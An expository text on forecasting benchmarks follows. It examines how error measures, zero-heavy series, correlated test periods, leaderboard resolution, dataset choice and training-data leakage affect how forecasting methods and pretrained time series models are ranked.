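Shchur and colleagues replaced the pooled CRPS with the scaled quantile loss, which divides each series' quantile loss by the same seasonal scale as MASE. Every series within a task then has a similar influence, whatever its volume. In the example of the 100 pages, this measure would behave like the mean MASE. Without the change, the leaderboard's point score would depend mostly on small series and its probabilistic score mostly on large ones. However, tiny scales can now distort the probabilistic score too. They checked that no task has this problem, and they also report the pooled measures in a supplement.

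fev-bench presents its results as a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. In the original comparison, the pretrained model Chronos-2 had a skill score of 35.5% on MASE, so its errors were typically 35.5% below the seasonal naive forecast's. The second figure is the win rate, the average share of the other models that a model beats on a task. It gives exactly the same order as the mean rank, since with M models

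win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

Models that crash on a task get the seasonal naive score for that task, and models trained on the task's data get the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Tasks with more than 2,000 series have only one test window, as in M5.

TIME deals with flat series before scoring. Its software flags a series if its five most common values make up most of the observations, or if its values vary too little, as measured by entropy. It also flags series that look like random noise. Qiao and colleagues then decide case by case, with help from a language model, whether to remove each one.

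These filters would catch many intermittent series as well as broken sensors. A product that never sells more than four units a day has at most five different values, so it always meets the first criterion. If its sales are independent from day to day, it should usually meet the noise criterion too. Unless the reviewers keep such products, results on TIME provide little evidence of how well a model forecasts them.

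Qiao and colleagues also compared two levels of averaging. The main leaderboard first averages the errors within a task and then divides by the seasonal naive score. In a separate analysis, they divided the errors of each series separately and took the geometric mean over series, which changed the ranking of the models. They leave open which level is better. Dividing each series separately is less practical on data with zeros, because the seasonal naive error is more often 0 for a single series than for a whole task.

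A forecast can also have a good average score and still be useless. Qiao and colleagues show a test window in which TimesFM-2.5 has a MASE of 0.66, apparently much better than the naive forecast, but misses all the distinctive spikes. They recommend looking at plots of the forecasts as well as the scores.

### How many test windows are mostly zeros

The effect of these rules depends on how much of the data is zero. Schoess and von Wangenheim counted the exact zeros in every official test window of GIFT-Eval and BOOM. The first column of figures below gives the share of all windows. For the other two, they calculated the share within each configuration and then averaged these shares, giving each configuration equal weight, so the columns are not directly comparable.

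| Benchmark | Zeros in the window | Share of windows | Share of data points | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | At least 40% | 24.19% | 12.30% | 6.74% |
| GIFT-Eval | At least 80% | 12.02% | 3.96% | 0.28% |
| GIFT-Eval | At least 90% | 8.69% | 3.27% | 0.11% |
| BOOM | At least 40% | 1.55% | 0.87% | 0.30% |
| BOOM | At least 90% | 1.55% | 0.86% | 0.30% |

About one GIFT-Eval window in eight is at least 80% zeros, but these windows contain only 0.28% of the volume by which CRPS is divided. Replacing an all-zero forecast with a perfect one in all these windows would lower a configuration's CRPS, before division by the seasonal naive score, by only 0.0028 on average. A forecast that is far too high can raise CRPS without limit, because its error can exceed the windows' small volume. CRPS on GIFT-Eval can therefore reveal a model that greatly overestimates demand, but it barely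 distinguishes a good forecast of rare sales from a forecast of none.

MASE gives these windows more influence because it does not weight them by volume. Their overall influence is still modest, since they hold 4% of the data points in an average configuration. An overall GIFT-Eval score therefore mainly reflects performance on series with regular activity. By comparison, windows with at least 80% zeros make up 46% to 85% of all windows in the five sparse datasets that Schoess and von Wangenheim assembled.

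BOOM has even fewer windows with many zeros, and nearly all of them are at least 90% zeros. Normalisation may explain part of this. *This Time is Different* reports that Datadog normalised every series using the first 90% of its values. If this included subtracting the mean, a signal that alternated between 0 and other values would lose its exact zeros, and a constant signal, whatever its level, would become all zeros. The 1.55% would then mostly count flat series and miss intermittent ones.

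### Significance tests with many series

Large collections make very small differences statistically significant. Suppose method 1's MASE is 0.01 lower than method 2's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across series. With 100 independent series, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05, five times the difference itself. With 145,063 series, the number in the Wikipedia competition, the standard error is 0.0013, so the same 0.01 difference is 7.6 standard errors from zero, above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

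That calculation assumes that the series are independent, which they are not if they cover the same dates. All the Wikipedia pages had the same 62 test days. If the counting service fails on one of those days and the file shows zeros, every method with positive forecasts scores badly on thousands of pages. A holiday during the 28 test days of M5 would affect many products in all ten stores. Such events tend to favour the same method on many series, so the differences in score between two methods are correlated across series.

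If every pair of series has a correlation of r in these differences, n series carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 145,063 pages are worth about 100 independent pages. The standard error is back at 0.05, and the difference of 0.01 is nowhere near significant. Adding more pages would not help, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 100 here. Testing on more periods would help, since a different holiday or outage would affect each one.

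The same issue affects the bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals. It draws many random samples from the results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between samples. It treats each item it draws as independent of the others. *When, Not How Much* resamples whole series, which correctly keeps the windows of one series together but treats different series as independent even when they cover the same week. Resampling blocks of dates, with all series from those dates together, would account for events that affect many series, but it requires a benchmark with many test periods.

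### Intervals for gaps on leaderboards

Wen and colleagues tested whether a standard neural network could match more specialised designs on GIFT-Eval. They trained a generic Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on public and artificial data, and compared it with three leading models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1. They resampled the benchmark's 97 configurations to calculate bootstrap intervals for the ratio of the Transformer's overall score to each model's. All the 95% intervals, for both MASE and CRPS, included 1. The results therefore do not show whether the Transformer is better or worse than any of the three, although the leaderboard gives each model a different place.

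This does not prove that the models are equally good, because a wide interval can include both 1 and values that would mean an important difference. The 97 configurations are also not independent, because they come from 28 datasets, four of which supply eight each. Allowing for this would probably widen the intervals, so it would not strengthen the evidence for the apparent differences.

Shchur and colleagues resampled the 100 fev-bench tasks in the same way. Chronos-2's lead over the other models was significant, but the difference between the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, was not.

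Sikder and Pillutla define a leaderboard's resolution as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. They treat results from the same source as related. On GIFT-Eval, the resolution is 6.8 places of mean rank, while neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 places apart and the whole top ten spans 11 places.

| Leaderboard | Sources treated as independent | Resolution divided by typical gap | Neighbouring pairs in the top ten that differ significantly |
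|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 families of datasets | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, grouped by domain | 23 groups | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

The one significant pair on GIFT-Eval is no longer significant after a correction for testing nine pairs. Detecting a typical gap there would take about 48 times as many datasets, because precision improves only with the square root of their number. Published claims often rest on gaps below this threshold. For example, *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that three sizes of Datadog's newer model lead the other pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, and that the smallest of the three is 1.7 places ahead of the next competitor in mean CRPS rank. That gap is well below 6.8, though 6.8 is only a rough guide because the resolution varies by pair and measure.

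The number of entries that may share first place also depends on the averaging rule. On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla could not separate a group of three entries, including the leader, when they used mean rank. The group had 17 entries when they used the geometric mean.

The two BOOM rows come from the same forecasts and differ only in what counts as independent. All ten leading models can be statistically separated if each series counts as independent, but four of the nine differences are no longer significant if series from the same domain are grouped together. Even grouping by domain treats a database and a network as unrelated, although both belong to Datadog's systems and may react to the same failure in the same hour.

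## How the choice of dataset changes the ranking of methods

Leaderboards average over many datasets, which hides how much the ranking of methods changes from one to another. In the Monash archive's own tests of standard methods, exponential smoothing came first on cash withdrawals and last on Wikipedia page views. Zeros account for only part of such reversals. Seasonal patterns and each method's settings also affect the ranking, and a pretrained model's training data may have included the test data.

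### Recurrent networks against ETS and ARIMA

Around 2020, forecasters disagreed about whether neural networks could beat automatic statistical methods without expert tuning. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this on six datasets against two statistical benchmarks, ETS and ARIMA, which both fit a separate model to each series. ETS forecasts by exponential smoothing and can include a trend and a seasonal pattern, while ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and errors.

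The study compared 36 recurrent network designs with these benchmarks, combining four architectures, three types of network unit and three training algorithms. Each network learned from many series at once. The study also ran a pooled regression, which uses one linear formula for all series to predict the next value from a fixed number of preceding values, called lags. For Wikipedia, it used only the first 997 pages and forecast 59 days.

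The table gives mean sMAPE, using the modified form for the three datasets that the study describes as containing zeros (Wikipedia, NN5 and tourism). CIF 2016 was a small competition with artificial and banking series.

| Dataset | Series | ARIMA | ETS | Pooled regression, 10 lags | Pooled regression, more lags | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 997 | 47.96 | 53.50 | 122.43 | 47.47 | 45.62 |
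| NN5 | 111 | 25.91 | 21.57 | 30.21 | 22.41 | 21.53 |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 19.74 | 19.02 | 31.29 | 21.10 | 19.44 |
| CIF 2016 | 72 | 11.70 | 11.88 | 14.67 | 12.89 | 10.23 |
| M3, monthly | 1,428 | 14.25 | 14.14 | 14.73 | 14.36 | 14.11 |
| M4, monthly | 48,000 | 13.08 | 13.53 | 14.18 | 13.75 | 13.38 |

ARIMA beats ETS on Wikipedia and loses to it on NN5 and tourism. But the largest difference on Wikipedia is between two settings of the same method. Giving the pooled regression more than ten lags lowered its error by 75 points, more than 13 times the gap between ARIMA and ETS. Researchers who tested only ten lags would have dismissed a method that can beat both. The longer version presumably used 1.25 times the 59-day horizon, or about 74 lags. The regression forecasts recursively, so from day 11 on, the ten-lag version uses only its own forecasts as input. With 74 lags, 16 of the inputs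 are still recorded values when it forecasts day 59, the last day of the horizon.

The last column is too favourable to the networks because it shows the best of many variants, picked after the test. The 90 variants tested on Wikipedia, including versions with and without prior removal of seasonality and with two input lengths, scored from 45.62 to 71.25. The 72 variants tested on tourism scored from 19.44 to 199.97, and a forecast of 0 for every month would score about the same as the worst of them. The design that Hewamalage and colleagues recommend for general use beat ETS on Wikipedia, with a score of 47.14, but not on tourism, where it scored 21.12.

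Some of the gains were also very small for the computing time they required. On NN5, the best network's error was 0.04 points below that of ETS, but tuning, training and running the network took 14.3 hours, compared with 53 seconds for ETS on the same number of processor cores.

Hewamalage and colleagues checked the differences with a paired test that compares two methods series by series. On tourism, CIF 2016, M3 and M4, no network was significantly better than the benchmarks, and on NN5 the networks significantly beat only ARIMA. On Wikipedia, some networks significantly beat both benchmarks. Five others had a lower mean error than ARIMA but were significantly worse in the paired test, presumably because ARIMA was a little better on most pages and much worse on a few.

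Rounding may have helped the networks on Wikipedia, because it turns small forecasts for days without views into exact zeros. If the ETS and ARIMA forecasts were not rounded, some of the networks' lead comes from rounding.

The comparison predates pretrained forecasting models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 on 1,000 of M4's monthly series and found that it performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018, but worse than the top four. On 101 macroeconomic series whose test values came after the models' documented training data, they found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and classical methods.

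On nine kinds of simulated series with a horizon of 12 steps, the pretrained model's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best on one or more kinds. The pretrained model was not as consistent for forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead. At short horizons, a pretrained model may be a safer choice for an unfamiliar dataset, even if it is seldom the most accurate.

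### Cash machines and page views in the Monash archive

Godahewa and colleagues ran a similar set of methods on the datasets in their archive, this time with all 145,063 Wikipedia pages. They added the statistical method Theta and simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same value for every future day. They did not run the pooled regression on the Wikipedia pages because it needed too much computation.

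| Method | NN5, sMAPE | NN5, MASE | Wikipedia, modified sMAPE | Wikipedia, MASE | Wikipedia, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 21.57 | 0.865 | 57.94 | 1.231 | 650 |
| Theta | 22.01 | 0.885 | 47.98 | 0.928 | 583 |
| ARIMA | 26.01 | 1.013 | 44.39 | 0.890 | 595 |
| Pooled regression | 30.30 | 1.263 | – | – | – |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 35.50 | 1.521 | 45.87 | 0.924 | 590 |

RMSE is the root mean squared error, without scaling.

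ARIMA again beats ETS on Wikipedia and loses to it on NN5. Its lead on Wikipedia grew from 5.5 points on the earlier study's 997 pages to 13.6 points on the full set, so the order did not depend on those 997 pages. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Bergmeir worked on both and both used the same software for ETS and ARIMA.

Simple exponential smoothing helps to explain the reversal. It finished last on NN5, where its flat forecasts miss the weekly cycle of withdrawals. On Wikipedia, where Hewamalage and colleagues found very little seasonality, it beat ETS by 12 points. ETS can select simple exponential smoothing for a series, so it could have produced the better forecasts, but it often selected a more complex model, probably one with a trend that it then extended for 59 days. This explanation does not depend on zeros, although they may have made model selection harder.

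Godahewa and colleagues report means and medians of five measures on NN5, and the five methods rank in the same order on all ten. The 111 series are similar, with few zeros and a shared weekly pattern, so the measures tend to give the same ranking.

The ranking is less stable when the task or the settings change. When the compilers summed the withdrawals by week, the pooled regression rose to first of five methods on MASE. It ranked fourth on the daily data partly because its input was short. The compilers set the number of lags to 1.25 times the seasonal period, which gave it about nine. The version with a longer input in the 2021 comparison scored 22.41, which would have put it ahead of ARIMA.

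Ben Taieb and colleagues kept one learning algorithm, which finds past stretches that resemble the present one, and varied how it produced the 56 daily forecasts for each cash machine in NN5. Recursive and direct methods, which forecast one day at a time, did worse than methods that forecast all 56 days at once or in blocks. Removing the seasonal pattern before forecasting improved accuracy in every configuration. A method can therefore rank first on NN5 because of how it handles seasonality and long horizons, whatever its underlying algorithm.

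### Tourism at three frequencies

In the tourism competition, Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that methods using only a series' own history were more accurate than models that add explanatory variables, and that the naive forecast was hard to beat on yearly data. A follow-up online contest was open to anyone who wanted to improve on the published results. *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series* (Baker and Howard, 2011) describes the winning entry, which had the lowest MASE on the 518 yearly series but only the second-lowest on the quarterly and monthly series.

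For a single forecast step of a single series, MAPE and MASE always rank methods in the same order, because each divides every method's error by the same number. *Tourism competition data* (2016), which presents the data as an R package, includes an example from one series. The best method changes with the horizon but is the same on both measures: the naive forecast at step 2 (MAPE 4.77%, MASE 0.63), ARIMA at steps 4 and 8, and ETS at step 6. The two measures can disagree only after averaging, because MAPE gives more weight to periods with small values and MASE to series with small scales.

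On the yearly series in the Monash archive, this weighting changes the order a great deal.

| Method | Mean sMAPE | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 31.96 | 3.015 | 2.360 | 90,654 |
| ARIMA | 33.44 | 3.775 | 2.719 | 95,033 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 34.14 | 3.253 | 2.442 | 95,579 |
| ETS | 36.56 | 3.395 | 2.373 | 94,819 |
| Pooled regression | 46.94 | 3.516 | 2.356 | 82,683 |

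The pooled regression has the best MAE but by far the worst mean sMAPE. Its median sMAPE is only 16.88, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have raised the mean. Those forecasts were probably for series with small values, which hardly affect MAE. ARIMA is second on mean sMAPE and last on mean MASE.

Short histories and large differences in scale are enough to make the measures disagree, and none of the disagreement here comes from zeros. Modified sMAPE differs from ordinary sMAPE by at most 0.05 on these series, and the difference would be larger if many values were close to 0.

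MASE values around 3 are unsurprising for series with strong trends, even though they look poor. If visitor numbers rise by the same amount every year, the naive forecast misses by one, two, three and then four years' growth, which gives a MASE of 2.5.

On the quarterly and monthly series, where annual seasons matter most, ETS has the lowest mean sMAPE and MASE. Theta has a lower MAE than ETS on the quarterly data, at 7,656 against 8,926.

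### How often the measures agree on the winner

The results that Godahewa and colleagues report for 20 datasets give a rough indication of how much the choice of measure matters. On 15 of them, the method with the lowest mean MASE also has the lowest mean modified sMAPE.

Zeros left ordinary sMAPE undefined for at least one method on four of the 20 datasets: Wikipedia, car parts, hourly road traffic and hourly electricity use. MASE and modified sMAPE agree on the winner in all four of these datasets and in 11 of the other 16, which suggests that zeros don't make every ranking arbitrary. But both measures tend to favour low forecasts on series with many zeros, so they can agree on the wrong method. MASE, modified sMAPE, raw MAE and raw RMSE all agree on the winner in only nine of the 20 datasets.

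No method leads on all four measures in any of the four largest collections (Wikipedia and the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M4), which have between 23,000 and 145,063 series each. Some of the differences are slight. On the quarterly M4 data, for example, Theta's RMSE is 0.2% lower than that of ETS, which leads on the other three measures. A larger collection makes each average more precise, but the averages still weight the series differently, so different methods can lead however many series there are.

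Even the two versions of sMAPE can rank methods differently. The hourly traffic rates are small enough for the floor in modified sMAPE to affect the scores. On this dataset, TBATS, a method for series with several seasonal patterns, beats Theta on ordinary sMAPE (70.59 to 82.44) but loses to it on modified sMAPE (12.58 to 8.73).

The car-part data, which cover monthly sales of 2,674 parts, are the clearest case of intermittent demand in the archive. The pooled regression has the lowest mean error on every measure. Its MAE is 23% below that of Theta, the runner-up, but its RMSE is only 6% below. A larger advantage in MAE than in RMSE is typical of forecasts close to 0.

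Its median modified sMAPE, 30.30, also suggests this, because it is exactly the score of a forecast of 0 in all 12 months for a part that sells one unit in two of them. Each of those two months has an error of 181.8. The median for Theta and for simple exponential smoothing, 45.45, is the score of the same forecast for a part that sells one unit in three of the months. Other forecasts could give the same medians, but many of the forecasts were probably rounded to 0. The archive's comparison doesn't include an all-zero forecast, so it doesn't show whether the winning method beats one.

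Because datasets vary so much, researchers who pick their own test sets can influence which method ranks first. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, cite an experiment in which 46% of the models compared could be made to look like the best by choosing just four suitable datasets.

### M4 and the Kaggle competitions

M4 is the largest test of methods on series without intermittent demand. Its organisers also excluded series with missing values, and for most frequencies they required more than three full seasonal cycles. Companies often have to forecast series that don't meet these criteria. Bojer and Meldgaard therefore examined six Kaggle competitions based on real organisations' forecasting tasks.

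| Competition | Series | Share with some intermittency | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, weekly sales by department | 3,331 | 16% | Weighted MAE |
| Walmart, products affected by storms | 255 | Over 98% | RMSLE |
| Rossmann drugstores | 1,115 | Over 98% | Root mean squared percentage error |
| Wikipedia | About 145,000 | 26% | sMAPE |
| Favorita groceries | About 210,000 | Over 98% | Weighted RMSLE |
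| Restaurant visitors in the Recruit contest | 821 | Over 98% | RMSLE |

RMSLE, the root mean squared logarithmic error, compares logarithms after adding 1 to the forecast and the actual value, so zeros cause no division problem. The best forecast also changes with the error measure. For a product that sells one unit on 30% of days and none on the rest, the best constant forecast is 0 under absolute error, 0.23 under RMSLE and 0.3 under squared error. Contestants tune their entries to the official measure, so a method may win one of these contests as much because of the measure as because of the data.

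Bojer and Meldgaard described each series by features such as trend strength and entropy. Most of the Kaggle collections had higher entropy than M3 and M4, which makes them harder to forecast. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute part of this difference to the M competitions' exclusion of intermittent series. The Wikipedia data again differed from the product-level sales data, with stronger trends and daily values more closely related to those of the day before.

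The winning methods changed along with the datasets. Theta won M3 in 2000. The winner of M4 combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, and the runner-up used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A recurrent network won the Wikipedia contest. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that tree-based methods dominated the top ranks of M5, where most series are intermittent.

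Trees may have won the retail contests for reasons other than zeros. Those contests also supplied product groups and other variables that can help explain sales, which trees can use easily and which M4 did not offer. The contests also took place years apart, while the software for trees and neural networks was improving quickly.

In both M4 and the Kaggle contests, combinations of models that learn from many series at once tended to beat single models fitted to one series. Because this result holds on data with and without intermittent series, the evidence for it is stronger than any single contest could provide.

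### Test data that models saw in training

Classical methods learn from the history of the series they forecast, so hiding the test period keeps a comparison fair. But a pretrained model may have already been trained on data from that period. Meyer and colleagues call this direct leakage if the training data included the test series, and indirect leakage if it included related series from the same dates. For instance, a model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American prices in the same weeks.

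Of the 401 datasets traced to 22 models, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Overlap between training and test data is hard to check because the same data circulate under several names. One set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in some repositories and "ECL" in another, and solar data from Alabama exist at several time steps. An hourly traffic dataset was apparently used both to train TimesFM and to test it on the Monash archive.

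Schoess and von Wangenheim checked the documentation of the 12 pretrained models in *When, Not How Much* against their five test datasets.

| Test data | Models whose sources overlap | Models that exclude the data | Models with too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| New York taxi pickups | 9 (from earlier years) | 1 | 2 |
| Favorita | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| M5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
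| Amazon purchases | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Toto 2.0 is the only one of the 12 models whose documentation rules out training on the Wikipedia data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory report that the training data of TimesFM-3 include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023. The Kaggle test period ended in 2017 and the archive's extended version ends in June 2022, so both fall within the period that the training data cover. Comparing TimesFM-3 with ARIMA on these pages is therefore unequal, because ARIMA has to forecast values that may have been in TimesFM-3's training data.

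How much a model gains from this overlap is less certain. Meyer and colleagues mention documented cases where it improved test scores by more than 50%. But the results for sparse Wikipedia pages in *When, Not How Much* show no sign of memorised answers. If the models had remembered which days had views, their forecasts should have reliably ranked those days above the others, yet the best model barely improved on a simple reference.

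Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect on daily rainfall, another kind of data with many zeros. They used Amazon's pretrained model Chronos because its training files are public, and matched 299 test windows to those files day by day. For comparison, they took 300 windows over the same years from neighbouring rain gauges whose records are not in the training data. Each window had 512 days of history and a horizon of 64 days.

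Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data, probably because their rainfall was harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage from training on a gauge's own record was below 5.2% of the model's training loss, or below 5.7% if nearby gauges count as related. Five models from other families, whose published training data do not include these gauges, showed the same gap between the two groups, which suggests that the gap comes from the rainfall rather than from memorization.

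A second experiment showed why the advantage was small. The researchers inserted copies of test windows into the training data of six models and continued training. Five models forecast the copied windows measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures, while the sixth, a version of Moirai, showed no effect after 320. Chronos was probably trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once in its original training. The Wikipedia pages are part of several collections, and nobody has published a comparable count for them, so the small effect on rainfall may not carry over to them.

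MASE could not have detected any of this, because about 73% of the days were dry and the median forecast was 0 on most of them. One version of Chronos had an average MASE of 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as a forecast of no rain. Versions with 20 million and 709 million parameters had identical scores on nearly all windows. Yang and colleagues therefore judged the models by the probability they gave to the rainfall that occurred, and they advise checking that a measure gives different scores to different models.

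### What a win on each dataset can show

The table assumes that the winner's lead is larger than chance would explain.

| Dataset | What a win can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | The method copes with spikes and weak seasonality on a very large number of series | That it predicts days without readers, since many zeros are missing counts; for most pretrained models, that it works on unseen data |
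| NN5 | The method captures a strong weekly pattern over 56 days | That it can forecast intermittent demand, or series unlike these 111 cash machines |
| Tourism, monthly and quarterly | The method handles annual seasons in fairly short histories | That it copes with zeros or daily data |
| Tourism, yearly | The method extends trends sensibly from as few as seven values | Much about accuracy in general, unless it also wins on other measures and beats the naive forecast |
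| Car parts | The method has low errors on monthly demand for slow-moving parts | That it is useful for ordering stock, unless it also beats the all-zero forecast on squared error |
| M4 | The method works on a wide range of regular series | Anything about intermittent series, which the organisers excluded |
| M5 | The method forecasts Walmart's sales well across levels, from single products to the total | That it forecasts slow-moving products well, since totals carry three quarters of the weight |
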